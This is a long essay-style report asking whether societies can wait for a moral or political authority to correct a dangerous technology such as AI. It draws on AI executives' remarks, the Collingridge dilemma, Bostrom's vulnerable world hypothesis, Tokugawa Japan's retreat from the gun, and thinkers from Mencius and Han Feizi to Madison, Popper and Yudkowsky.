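# Can Societies Rely on a Moral Authority to Correct a Dangerous Technology?

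## What it means to wait for a moral authority

When a technology becomes dangerous, people often expect a person or institution with the moral authority to set things right, such as a wise ruler, a religious leader, scientists, the state or a world body. Waiting for one to act is a strategy even when nobody has chosen it, because the technology keeps developing in the meantime. Philosophers and religious thinkers have long argued over this expectation, and some of the plainest recent statements of it come from people who run artificial intelligence (AI) companies.

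### Two executives on AI

In June 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, for his "p(doom)", an informal term for the probability that advanced AI will destroy human civilisation. Fridman put his own at about 10%. Pichai gave no figure, but the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai* records his reasoning. He said that an organisation whose people share the same incentives can achieve almost anything, whereas humanity as a whole is very hard to organise. But if the probability of doom is truly high, all of humanity will at some point want to prevent it and will make progress against it together. Pichai called this a "self-modulating aspect" of the danger. He was optimistic even though he thought the underlying risk was "actually pretty high".

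*Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page on the website for industry critics Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the remark as an egregious case of a wider habit, in which people in the industry say that regulation will fix the danger while policymakers in Washington think that the companies have their systems under control. This is a little unfair to Pichai, who also told Fridman that one has to "work very, very hard" to harness the technology, and who did not mention regulation in that answer. But he did not name any other body that should act either, only "all of humanity". PPC Land's *Google CEO addresses AI doom scenarios with self-modulating safety theory* (2025) describes him as appealing to humanity's historical pattern of meeting such challenges, but he cited no examples.

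Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, took a similar view in an October 2025 conversation with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He expected "some really bad stuff to happen", as it had with earlier technologies, and thought society would develop some guardrails, according to a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building*. He wanted careful safety testing only for models that become extremely superhuman. Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, went further and said that "we really do need to wait" until such models exist or are close. He thought early restrictions would damage America while China carried on without them, and that falling behind would be the greater danger. His argument is based on the harm early restrictions would do, whereas Pichai predicts that help will come.

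His prediction resembles a much older claim that when disorder grows bad enough, a rightful authority will arise and set things right. This report calls it the restoration-of-order argument, though no school of thought goes by that name. On this view, disorder produces its own remedy, and worse conditions make rescue more likely. A thermostat works this way, but only because somebody has already installed the sensor, the wiring and the boiler.

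The legal scholar Simon Chesterman has a related complaint about the literature on governing AI. In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), he reviews a book by Matthijs Maas that runs to more than 600 pages and uses the word "we" more than 400 times. He objects that explaining why "we" need global rules doesn't explain why the states and companies that hold the power would create them. The same objection could be made to Pichai's use of "humanity" and Altman's use of "society".

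### Waiting, appealing, obeying and building

To wait for a moral authority is to leave the first move to one that has not yet acted and may not yet exist, whereas to appeal is to ask a particular authority to act. The AI industry moved from waiting towards appealing during 2026. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, advocated a coordinated slowdown so that people could better understand the risks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Is It Possible To Slow Down Development of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). In October the Google executive James Manyika called AI too important not to regulate and warned that its capabilities should not outrun the management of its risks, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'*. By early December Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all, on a single day, asked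 for strict limits, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. An appeal still depends on somebody else's answer, but it goes to a body that can refuse, so people who appeal can find out sooner than people who wait that the authority will not help.

Obeying an authority requires that it has already given instructions, as when a chip maker cancels a sale because United States export controls forbid it. Building an authority means creating a body, or giving an existing one the staff and powers it lacks, before the need becomes acute. Governments did some of this around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, which led to new AI safety institutes on several continents. Such institutions also need upkeep after they are founded. Chesterman observes that two years after Bletchley, Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes, and the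 next summit he discusses had replaced "safety" in its title with "action".

### Authority, power and capacity

A moral authority is a person or body whose judgement of right and wrong others feel bound to respect, whether or not it can compel them. Pope Leo XIV used this authority in May 2026 when he issued *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. No company has a legal duty to follow the encyclical, and respect alone will not stop a dangerous product.

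Enforcement power is the ability to make people comply, through law, money or force. The United States government uses this power when it restricts exports of advanced chips, which developers need to train the most capable models. Institutional capacity is the staff, knowledge, legal powers, money and procedures that let a body notice a danger and act on it. A company that can test its own model for dangerous abilities and withhold it has much of this capacity, though it has no legal power over its rivals.

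Chesterman argues that in AI, states keep formidable powers to coerce and regulate, while a small number of companies hold much of the expertise and infrastructure and decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. The wording of the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in 2024, reflects this split. The states committed to making their digital legislation comply with international law, but only called on technology companies to respect human rights.

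A government may also choose not to use a power it holds. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted export controls on the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained system) of certain advanced AI models. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, but kept controls on chips.

### What "reliable" requires

Waiting for a moral authority is reliable only if the authority consistently notices the danger, wants to act, is able to act, and does so before the harm is irreversible. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, stated two similar requirements in the early 1980s. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) summarizes them as knowing about the harm that a technology does or will do, and still having some way to alter the technology to prevent that harm. Willingness to act becomes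 a separate requirement when the people who see the danger and the people who can stop it have interests of their own.

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), a paper about robots that run on general AI models, proposes a strict test for what counts as acting. A response counts when it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, activates a funded mechanism or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count by themselves. An encyclical or a summit declaration would therefore fail the test, even if it later led someone else to act.

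Suppose that each of the four conditions holds with probability 0.8, given that the earlier ones hold. These numbers are invented for illustration. The probability that all four hold is their product:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.4096, or about 0.41.

An authority that would probably meet each condition therefore fails more often than it succeeds. To have a 0.9 chance of meeting them all, it would need a chance of about 0.97 on each. The acceptable chance of success depends on the harm. A chance of 0.41 may be tolerable for a nuisance that a later law can undo, but a second attempt cannot undo irreversible harm.

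The phrase "given that the earlier ones hold" is important because the conditions influence one another. A government that has recognised a danger may be far more willing to act on it. Pichai in effect argues that a great enough danger makes both recognition and willingness certain. If he is right, those two probabilities become 1, and with ability and timeliness still at 0.8, the result rises to 0.64. But a danger so plain that everyone agrees about it has probably advanced a long way, so timeliness may suffer. If it falls to 0.3 (again an invented number), the result is 0.24, lower than at the start. Chesterman holds that major change in the institutions of world order requires crisis. His examples are the League of Nations, which came after the First World War, and the United Nations, which came after the Second.

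Having several possible rescuers helps, but less than one might think. If two authorities each had a 0.41 chance of success and acted independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 0.65. In practice, they are rarely independent. When companies and legislators count on each other to act, each has a reason to do less.

### Why timing is hard

Even a willing and capable authority has to decide when to act, and two problems make that difficult. Collingridge described one of them, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to change early, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify control. Once the harms are plain, changing it takes a great deal of money and time, as Genus and Stirling (2018) recount in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

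His example was the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Decades later the harms were easy to see, but other technologies had grown up around the car, so changing it meant changing many of them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. Those same steps make the technology hard to remove, which is why the tension is difficult to escape.

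Someone who waits learns more about a technology but loses some control over it. Acting early also has drawbacks. Chesterman compares the United States, which fell behind in stem-cell research after a moratorium in 2001, with governments that are struggling with the harms of social media after two decades of inaction.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, calls the current AI version of the problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. This adds to Collingridge the small but useful point that rules can become as hard to change as the technology.

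Collingridge did not regard the dilemma as hopeless. The position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) makes this point against fatalistic uses of it. Collingridge recommended favoring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and reverse cheaply. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but engage much less with his proposals, which included keeping several technical options open, limiting entrenchment and making experts less dogmatic.

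Croy objected that the remedy requires some of the foresight Collingridge had ruled out. People must decide how much to spend on being able to correct mistakes, and in 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution any better than they could have predicted the pollution. Croy's own answer seems more practical. He argued that most technologies are neither wholly unpredictable nor already fixed, and that prediction becomes reliable by degrees. If he is right, there is often a middle period when people know enough to act and can still act cheaply. A society that waits until the danger is obvious to everyone is likely to miss that period.

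The other difficulty is the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. Even if legislators had perfect foresight, laws would still take time to draft, negotiate and enforce. This makes the pacing problem distinct from the Collingridge dilemma, in which legislators don't know what to put in an early law, however quickly they could pass it.

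The European Union's AI Act is an example of the pacing problem. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, ChatGPT arrived in late 2022, and legislators hurried to fit generative AI into the text, which they formally adopted in 2024. According to Liu, central obligations for some high-risk systems apply only from December 2027. Liu divides such delays into the time before effects become visible, the time institutions take to respond to a verified signal, and the time before support reaches the people affected. A government can be quick at one of these stages and slow at another.

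*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two problems also make each other worse. Uncertainty delays the decision to legislate, and slow legislation gives the technology more time to become entrenched. By the time a rule takes effect, the product may have changed and many people may depend on it.

Some people trust that a higher authority will step in, some reject waiting as too great a gamble, and others want to build institutions before the danger arrives. They disagree largely about what moral appeals achieve without enforcement, how quickly governments act on warnings, whether disasters produce effective rules, and what governments can now do about dangerous AI.

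## The case for expecting a higher authority to step in

The argument that a higher authority will restore order is more than two thousand years old, and its earliest versions concern misrule and war rather than technology. Modern writers have added reasons that do not depend on Heaven or a god. Some argue that nobody can safely hold back until an enforcer makes everyone do so, and others that leaders will act once a danger threatens their own lives. Supporters can also point to Japan, whose rulers, by one famous account, gave up guns for over two hundred years.

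### Kings and gods who return

Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE, lived when the Zhou dynasty had lost control of China and rival states were at war. He held high office in the state of Qi but gave it up because he did not find its king a suitable ruler. On the road home, a disciple remarked that he looked unhappy. Mencius replied, in the Chinese Text Project's *Gong Sun Chou II*, that a true king should arise in the course of five hundred years. More than seven hundred had passed since the Zhou dynasty began, so the king was overdue. Mencius thought conditions also favoured a true king's appearance. Since none had come, he concluded that Heaven did not yet want peace.

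In the last lines of his book (*Jin Xin II*, Chinese Text Project), Mencius gave the record behind his rule that a king arises about every five hundred years. He counted a little over five hundred years from the sage-kings Yao and Shun to King Tang, about as many from Tang to King Wen, and about as many from Wen to Confucius. Three intervals are thin evidence for a law of history, and the last ends with a teacher who never ruled a state, so the rule no longer predicts a king.

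Mencius had a better reason to expect a good ruler than the number of years since the last one. He held that a ruler who follows the proper course attracts helpers until the whole kingdom is ready to obey him, while a ruler who strays from it finds even his own relatives turning against him. If so, misrule makes rescue easier, because people look for someone better to follow and a good ruler would then need little force.

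Mencius still believed that people should act. He had travelled a thousand *li*, several hundred kilometres, to advise the king of Qi, and when he left he stopped for three nights near the border, hoping the king would recall him. If Heaven did want peace, he asked, "who is there besides me to bring it about?" He also criticised officials who passed responsibility upwards. One local governor had seen several thousand of his people die or scatter during years of famine, but told Mencius that the matter was outside his powers. Mencius asked whether a man who had taken charge of someone else's cattle and could find no pasture should return them to their owner or stand by and watch them die. The governor admitted his guilt, and so did the king when Mencius repeated the story to him.

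Mencius also cared about who intervened. An official asked him whether the state of Yan deserved attack, and he said that it did. The state of Qi then invaded. When someone accused him of advising the war, he answered that a murderer may deserve death, but only the chief criminal judge may order it, and only a "minister of Heaven" may punish a state. The people of Yan later rebelled against Qi. About a century later, the state of Qin ended the disorder in China by conquering its rivals and imposing harsh laws on them, which was hardly the restoration of order Mencius had hoped for. By then, Han Feizi, a philosopher whose work the Qin king admired, had argued that good kings come too rarely for any state to count on them.

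The Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture, has a purer form of the argument, one that doesn't depend on a date. On a battlefield, the warrior Arjuna does not want to fight his own relatives, and he talks with his charioteer Krishna, who is God in human form. In verses 4.7 and 4.8, Krishna tells him that whenever piety languishes and impiety gains the upper hand, "I create myself". He says he is born in age after age to protect the good, destroy evil-doers and establish piety. (The Sanskrit word behind "piety" is *dharma*, which also covers duty and right order.) Here the decline itself brings on the rescue. But Krishna does not say when he will come or how far the decline must go first, so no amount of further decline could prove the promise wrong.

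Krishna's promise is comforting, but Arjuna must still fight even though God has already arrived. Krishna says he has nothing left to gain but keeps acting, because if he stopped, people would copy him and the worlds would fall into ruin. He tells Arjuna to do his own duty, even badly, without attachment to the result, and he ranks action above the renunciation of action. The promise gives Arjuna courage to do work that remains his. A reader looking for an excuse could, however, cite Krishna's warning that it is dangerous to take on another person's duty, since most people can persuade themselves that a dangerous technology is someone else's responsibility.

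### Heidegger's god

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger applied the idea of a saving god to technology. In a 1966 interview with the magazine *Der Spiegel*, he famously said, "Only a god can save us." The magazine published the interview in 1976, after his death, as he had stipulated. The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben explains the context of the remark in a short essay on the website Autonomies (2025). Heidegger had just described technology's domination of the planet, which nothing seemed able to govern. In his view, philosophy, poetry, religion, the arts and politics had all lost their power to guide the peoples of the West and could not immediately change the state of the world.

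Heidegger understood technology as a way of seeing the world before it is a set of machines. People who see the world this way treat everything, including one another, as stock to be arranged and used. This worried him more than accidents or weapons did. When his interviewers objected that everything was functioning, he answered that this was exactly what was uncanny. A new regulation or a safer machine does not solve the problem, because its designer still treats the world as something to manage. If the problem lies that deep, no plan can remove it, and a remedy would have to come from a change in understanding that nobody can produce at will. Heidegger calls whatever might bring such a change "a god."

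Agamben stresses that this was not a prophecy, because Heidegger immediately added that people must prepare, through thinking and poetry, for either the god's appearance or its absence. This is a good deal less than Pichai promised. Heidegger thought that rescue was possible and that people could make themselves ready for it, but he gave no reason to expect it.

Critics have long accused Heidegger of passivity, and the interview supports the charge. His questioners repeatedly asked for guidance that citizens and politicians could use, and he said he had none. He doubted that democracy was the right political system for a technological age. He had joined the Nazi party in 1933, and in 1966 he still held that National Socialism had at first moved towards a satisfactory relationship with technology. A defender can reply that thinking is also a kind of action, and that a society which misunderstands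 its problem will keep choosing bad remedies. This is a fair defence of his diagnosis, but someone worried about a particular danger, such as a new pathogen or weapon, would not learn from the interview whom to ask for help or what to build.

### Why restraint may need an enforcer

A more practical argument starts from the cost of restraint. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten companies are developing a risky technology and that holding back costs a company 5 units of profit. Each company that holds back makes all ten safer, which is worth 1 unit to each. If all ten hold back, each gains 10 units and loses 5, so they would all prefer this to nobody holding back.

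But a company that carries on while the other nine hold back gets 9 units of safety and pays nothing, which beats 5. A company that holds back alone gains 1 and pays 5, which leaves it at minus 4. Whatever the others do, holding back makes a company 4 units worse off, so none does it, although all of them would gain if all did. In general, with *n* actors, a cost *c* and a benefit *b* to each actor, this trap exists whenever

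*b* < *c* < *nb*.

An enforcer can get companies out of the trap by fining every one that carries on. The fine has to exceed *c* − *b*, which is 4 units here. If the enforcer catches only half of the offenders, the fine has to exceed 8. An effective enforcer therefore needs institutions that can find offenders, as well as the power to punish them.

Thomas Hobbes made the classic political version of this argument in *Leviathan* (1651), written around the time of the English civil war. He argued that people who would all gain from peace cannot rely on one another's promises without a common power over them, because whoever keeps a promise first is at the mercy of the rest. Fear of violent death moves them to agree with one another to submit to a sovereign strong enough to punish anyone who breaks the peace. Hobbes compared sovereigns, who have no power above them, to armed gladiators facing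 one another, but he did not propose a sovereign of the whole world.

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas saw a different gap in Hobbes. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that people must never risk the existence of humanity through their actions. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) explains why Jonas thought Hobbes's kind of fear could not secure this. People naturally fear for their own lives when danger is close, and Jonas believed that this fear could for the most part prevent nuclear war. He worried more about a gradual catastrophe caused by growing production, consumption and population. Because nobody alive today will share the fate of distant generations, he thought people had to cultivate a fear for them deliberately. His "heuristics of fear" involves imagining what might happen and giving a bad forecast more weight than a good one.

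Fear of that kind may be too weak to win an election, because voters would have to accept austerity to protect people who have not been born. Jonas therefore considered whether a benign tyranny might be necessary, and whether it might have to rely on Plato's noble lie, a falsehood that rulers tell the public for its own good. The scholar Marianna Gensabella Furnari objects that the lie would defeat its purpose, because it forces on people a responsibility they should take on freely.

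Dinneen defends Jonas against the charge of authoritarianism. He reads the passages on tyranny as examples of the heuristics of fear, meant to frighten readers into changing willingly while they still could. This reading seems plausible, but it makes Jonas much less useful to those who want to wait for an authority to step in, because it treats a benign tyrant as the penalty for waiting too long. On either reading, Jonas leaves open how a society would get a tyrant who stays benign.

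The fullest modern case for strong authority is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). None has been black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely, with most people looking after their own interests and a few willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He counts as devastation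 anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

One of Bostrom's examples is "easy nukes". Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but he imagines that anyone could make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to use such a bomb and could not be deterred by punishment. In a world of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people, and no moral appeal would dissuade them all.

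Appeals also work poorly when the temptation is ordinary. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a share of a year's income but ruins civilisation if half the world takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% might tempt half of humanity. If people became altruistic enough to resist until the saving reached 2% instead of 1%, this would prevent disaster only if the saving was between 1% and 2%.

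He concludes that a general defence would require both policing good enough to stop almost any individual from carrying out a catastrophic act and global governance strong enough to bind states even where their security is at stake. To show what such policing might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones that software monitors in real time. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output. A global governing body could easily end an arms race by forbidding all states to use the weapon. If the only aim were to prevent devastation, a single dominant superpower could in theory fill this role.

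Bostrom does not recommend any of this outright. He warns that surveillance could help despots and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative, and he leaves open whether the benefits would outweigh the risks. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

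Bostrom considers whether the world could wait for a clear warning and then act quickly, and calls this "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization". Negotiators need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, settle its terms and set up the institutions to carry it out, and a country that agreed early may change its mind before the last one joins. All this could take longer than the time between a clear warning and the point when protection must be in place, and for some dangers the warning would never be clear to everyone.

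The argument from Hobbes to Bostrom gives good reason to think that some dangers need an enforcer, but not that one will appear. Setting up an enforcer is costly and benefits everyone, so the same problem can arise again. In the example of the ten companies, each would prefer the other nine to pay for the inspectors. Hobbes's fearful citizens have a motive to accept a sovereign once there is a candidate, but someone still has to be the first to accept one.

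### Leaders with something to lose

Self-interest might give governments the missing motive. When a factory poisons a river, the politicians who could stop it usually don't drink from that river, so they can wait until a disaster makes the public angry. Some people who worry about AI argue that it is different because a single accident with a powerful enough system could kill everyone, including heads of state, possibly without a smaller disaster first. A leader who understood this would treat the technology like a possible war with a rival power. On this view, governments will act without a warning shot (an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger danger plain) once they pay attention, which campaigners can help bring about.

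This argument is stronger than Pichai's because it relies on a small number of people who already command armies and police forces, rather than on all of humanity, which has no way to act as one. Its supporters point to nuclear weapons. Governments understood what an atomic bomb would do before anyone had set one off, and after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, but they could not agree on terms. The best-known American offer was the Baruch Plan.

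The same history shows that frightened leaders may instead pursue the dangerous technology. As Bostrom recounts, the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to warn President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. Officials took them seriously, and the government responded by building the bomb as quickly as possible. Many of the scientists justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would build the bomb first, but they continued after Germany's defeat. Although leaders on both sides of the Cold War lived within range of each other's missiles, their arsenals grew to 70,000 warheads by 1986, and decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament.

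In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1% chance of ending all life on Earth, and that ten more years of study would have settled the matter. He thinks the project's leaders might have gone ahead with the test anyway, for fear of a German bomb.

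A threat to leaders' own lives can lead them to speed up a dangerous technology rather than stop it, if they think that falling behind is deadlier. Ben Horowitz's remarks about China follow this pattern. The self-interest argument also depends on leaders believing in a danger they have not seen. People tend to change their minds much more often after something vivid happens to them than after reading a forecast, which is why Jonas thought that fear of distant harm had to be taught. The argument works best where the danger is visible and close, and where no rival would gain from the leaders' restraint.

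### Japan's retreat from the gun

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868, met those requirements unusually well. It is the best historical example of an authority that emerged from disorder and then held back a dangerous technology. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made the example famous.

In Perrin's account, Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, in the middle of a long civil war. Japanese smiths copied the weapon and then improved it. One improvement, mentioned in a 1979 Kirkus Reviews notice of the book, was a waterproof cover that let soldiers fire in the rain. By 1575, when the warlord Oda Nobunaga won the battle of Nagashino with 10,000 gunners, guns had proved more effective than swords, and Japanese weapons were arguably ahead of European ones. Yet after 1637 the Japanese turned away from guns for more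 than two hundred years, until the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with his warships in 1853.

Perrin observed that the Japanese had learned that progress in weapons meant faster killing and a loss of human stature. Europeans had discovered the same thing, but their backlash against firearms came to nothing. If he is right, moral distaste cannot explain the difference, since it existed in both places, and Japan must have had something else that Europe lacked.

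In a passage that the Nippon Foundation reproduces on its website, he proposed Japan's "historical experiment" as a model for a world trying to control nuclear weapons. He also thought it proved that a society without economic growth can be prosperous and civilised. The historian Richard Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, enjoyed the story but did not think it proved this at all.

Specialists have been more critical of Perrin's book. The blogger lupusyonderboy retells Perrin's account at length in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, but concedes that historians of Japan widely disparage the book and quotes one of them, Peter Lorge. Some of Perrin's material on the gun's arrival also calls for caution. Conlan, reviewing a later book on the subject, notes that Perrin relied heavily on a few narratives, including a colourful travel memoir by the Portuguese adventurer Fernão Mendes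 Pinto.

People dispute whether Japan gave up the gun at all. According to lupusyonderboy, citing Perrin's figures, in 1673 the government had a standing order for 53 large matchlocks one year and 334 small ones the next. For most of the eighteenth century, the order was 35 large and 250 small. At that later rate, 32 years of orders would total about 4,600 guns, fewer than half the number Nobunaga's men carried at Nagashino. That is a steep decline, but a state that had renounced guns would not have kept a standing order for them.

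Ordinary people kept guns too. In *Giving Up the Gun?*, Enomoto contrasts Perrin and other English-language writers with Japanese historians such as Fujiki, Tsukamoto and Takei. Takei's book title means roughly "the peasants who did not let go of their guns". Villagers used guns to hunt and to scare wild boar and deer away from their crops. Tokugawa Japan is therefore better described as a country that stopped fighting with guns and stopped improving them.

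Historians also disagree with Perrin about the cause. Japan had gone from constant war to internal peace, and the regional lords still had armies but no longer fought one another. Armies at peace have little reason to buy better weapons. Perrin himself reports that the shogun "was simply not interested" when Dutch traders offered him flintlock pistols, a newer design. This sounds more like indifference than self-denial, and indifference would not have required a great moral authority.

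Three conditions made the retreat possible, and each weakened the trap the ten companies are in. The shogunate was strong enough to punish lords who armed against it, and it could influence production by paying gunsmiths, many of whom went back to making swords. The country was isolated, so no neighbour was racing it. And because the country was at peace internally, a lord who held back lost very little.

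The Japanese case gives some support to the restoration-of-order argument, because a strong authority did grow out of a long civil war. But the shogunate was founded sixty years after guns arrived, and the unifiers won their wars partly by using them. Japan could survive that delay with matchlocks, but it would be too long for a technology able to do irreversible harm in its first decade.

The arrangement also depended on the absence of armed outsiders. Perry's ships carried artillery that Japan could not match, and within fifteen years of his arrival the shogunate had fallen and the country was rearming. Unlike a world authority, a national one would always have outsiders to fear, and its rivals in a race to develop a powerful technology could threaten it without crossing an ocean.

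## The case against waiting

People who argue against waiting object to relying on a rescuer, even if one sometimes comes, because wise and capable leaders are rare and nothing makes them appear when people need them. The Chinese philosopher Han Feizi argued this in the third century BCE against thinkers who wanted government to wait for a sage. James Madison and Karl Popper later made similar arguments about modern states, and Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the argument to the universe as a whole.

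### One good generation in a thousand

Han Feizi (also called Han Fei) came from the ruling family of the state of Han and left to seek a post in Qin, its powerful neighbour. According to Goldin's *Introduction* (2013), his rival Li Si entrapped him there, and Qin executed him on trumped-up charges in 233 BCE. Han Feizi had little faith in rulers and even less in the people around them, and he warned kings that even their wives and heirs might profit from their deaths.

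Chapter 40 of Han Feizi's book is a debate about what makes government work. An earlier thinker, Shen Dao, had argued that people obey a ruler because of his position, whatever his character. A critic objects that position is useless without a worthy ruler, so good government must wait for one. Han Feizi answers that sages like the legendary kings Yao and Shun appear once in a thousand generations, as do the worst tyrants, and nearly all rulers fall in between. A state that gives up law and position to wait for a sage will have order "in one out of one thousand generations of continuous chaos" (W. K. Liao's translation), while a state that keeps them will have disorder only under a tyrant. Han Feizi compares the two policies to fast horses galloping in opposite directions (translated in Pines 2013, *Submerged by Absolute Power*).

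The figure of a thousand is rhetorical, since Han Feizi did not count generations. Mencius estimated that a true king appears far more often, about once in five hundred years. But even at that rate, if a generation lasts 25 years, nineteen generations in twenty would have to manage without a sage.

Han Feizi also thought that an excellent rescuer could come too late to help. Someone who goes without food for a hundred days while waiting for fine grain and meat will starve, though plainer food would have saved him. An expert swimmer from Yue, on the distant south-eastern coast, cannot reach central China in time to save someone drowning there. The critic had compared the state to a chariot that needs a driver as skilled as the famous Wang Liang. Han Feizi replied that with good horses and sound chariots stationed every fifty *li* (about 20 kilometres), average drivers could cover a thousand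 *li* in a day.

In chapter 49 of his book, Han Feizi tells of a farmer who saw a hare run into a tree stump and break its neck. The farmer put down his plough and watched the stump, hoping for another hare, and became a laughing stock. Han Feizi aimed the story at people who wanted to govern by the methods of ancient kings. It applies equally to anyone who expects a rescue because one has happened before.

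His own remedy was law and position. Position is the power that belongs to an office, whoever holds it. "Law" is a narrow translation of *fa*, which also covers standards, methods and administrative rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legalism in Chinese Philosophy*, the word originally suggested tools such as compasses and set squares, which people considered more reliable than a craftsman's eye. An ordinary worker can draw a good circle with a compass.

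Under this system, the government publishes its laws so that even the humblest subject knows them. A minister proposes what he will do, and the ruler assigns him the task, then rewards or punishes him according to whether the result matches the proposal. Chief ministers rise from local posts, and generals from the ranks, based on their records. Only the ruler controls rewards and punishments, but he must not let his likes and dislikes affect them. The rules could be harsh. In one of Han Feizi's stories, a lord falls asleep drunk and his keeper of the hat covers him with a robe. When the lord wakes, he punishes the keeper of the robe for neglecting his job and the keeper of the hat for exceeding his.

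Han Feizi did not think a state could rely on virtuous officials, because it had hundreds of posts to fill and, by his reckoning, no more than ten honest and trustworthy men of the official class. He also thought persuasion was not enough to govern. Without rewards and punishments, he said, even the sages Yao and Shun could have gone from door to door arguing with people and still failed to govern three families.

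### Madison and Popper

Madison faced a similar problem when he defended the proposed United States Constitution in Federalist No. 10 (1787). He worried about factions, groups whose shared interest or passion sets them against other citizens' rights or the common good. He argued that the country could not count on wise leaders to reconcile these interests, because "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm." He added that a fair settlement often depends on indirect and remote considerations, which rarely prevail over someone's immediate interest. A technology that is profitable now and dangerous later presents this difficulty even to a well-meaning government.

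Madison thought a free society could not remove the causes of faction, so it had to control the effects. In a large republic with many competing interests, no single group could easily gain a majority and oppress the rest. In Federalist No. 51 (1788), he applied the same reasoning to the people in government. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary", he wrote, and if angels governed, nobody would need to restrain them. He considered elections the main control on government, but thought experience had shown the need for further precautions. He therefore wanted each branch to have both the means and a personal motive to resist the others.

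Madison's method goes beyond Han Feizi's rules, which bind everyone below the throne but leave the ruler to restrain himself. A government whose branches can block one another is less likely to do something terrible, but it may also be slow to act when it must. Madison's argument shows why nobody should wait for an enlightened statesman, but not that a divided government would stop a dangerous technology in time.

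In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper blamed Plato for making "Who should rule?" the central question of politics. The question invites answers such as "the best" or "the wisest", which nobody can object to, and the problem then looks solved once the right person has power. Popper wanted to ask instead how people could organise their institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers could not do too much damage. He thought rulers had rarely been better than average, morally or intellectually, and had often been worse, so it seemed mad to him to stake everything on the faint hope of getting excellent ones.

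Popper compared institutions to fortresses, which need a good garrison as well as a good design. So he thought the quality of leaders still matters, and that a society should keep looking for good ones while it prepares for bad ones. Applying his change of question to a dangerous technology means asking less about who will save everyone and more about which arrangements would limit the harm if the people in charge were no better than usual.

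### No threshold of horror

In his 2008 essay "Beyond the Reach of God", Yudkowsky argued against the feeling that something would stop a true catastrophe. Even someone who accepts the preceding argument for ordinary politics may have this feeling. Yudkowsky wrote the essay after concluding that it had misled him about the future.

He grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family and remembered believing in God as a child. He never expected God to fetch him a lemonade from the refrigerator, but he took for granted that God would intervene if something was awful enough, much as loving parents may let a toddler fall over but will not let the toddler be hit by a car. A child might argue about where the threshold lay without doubting that there was one.

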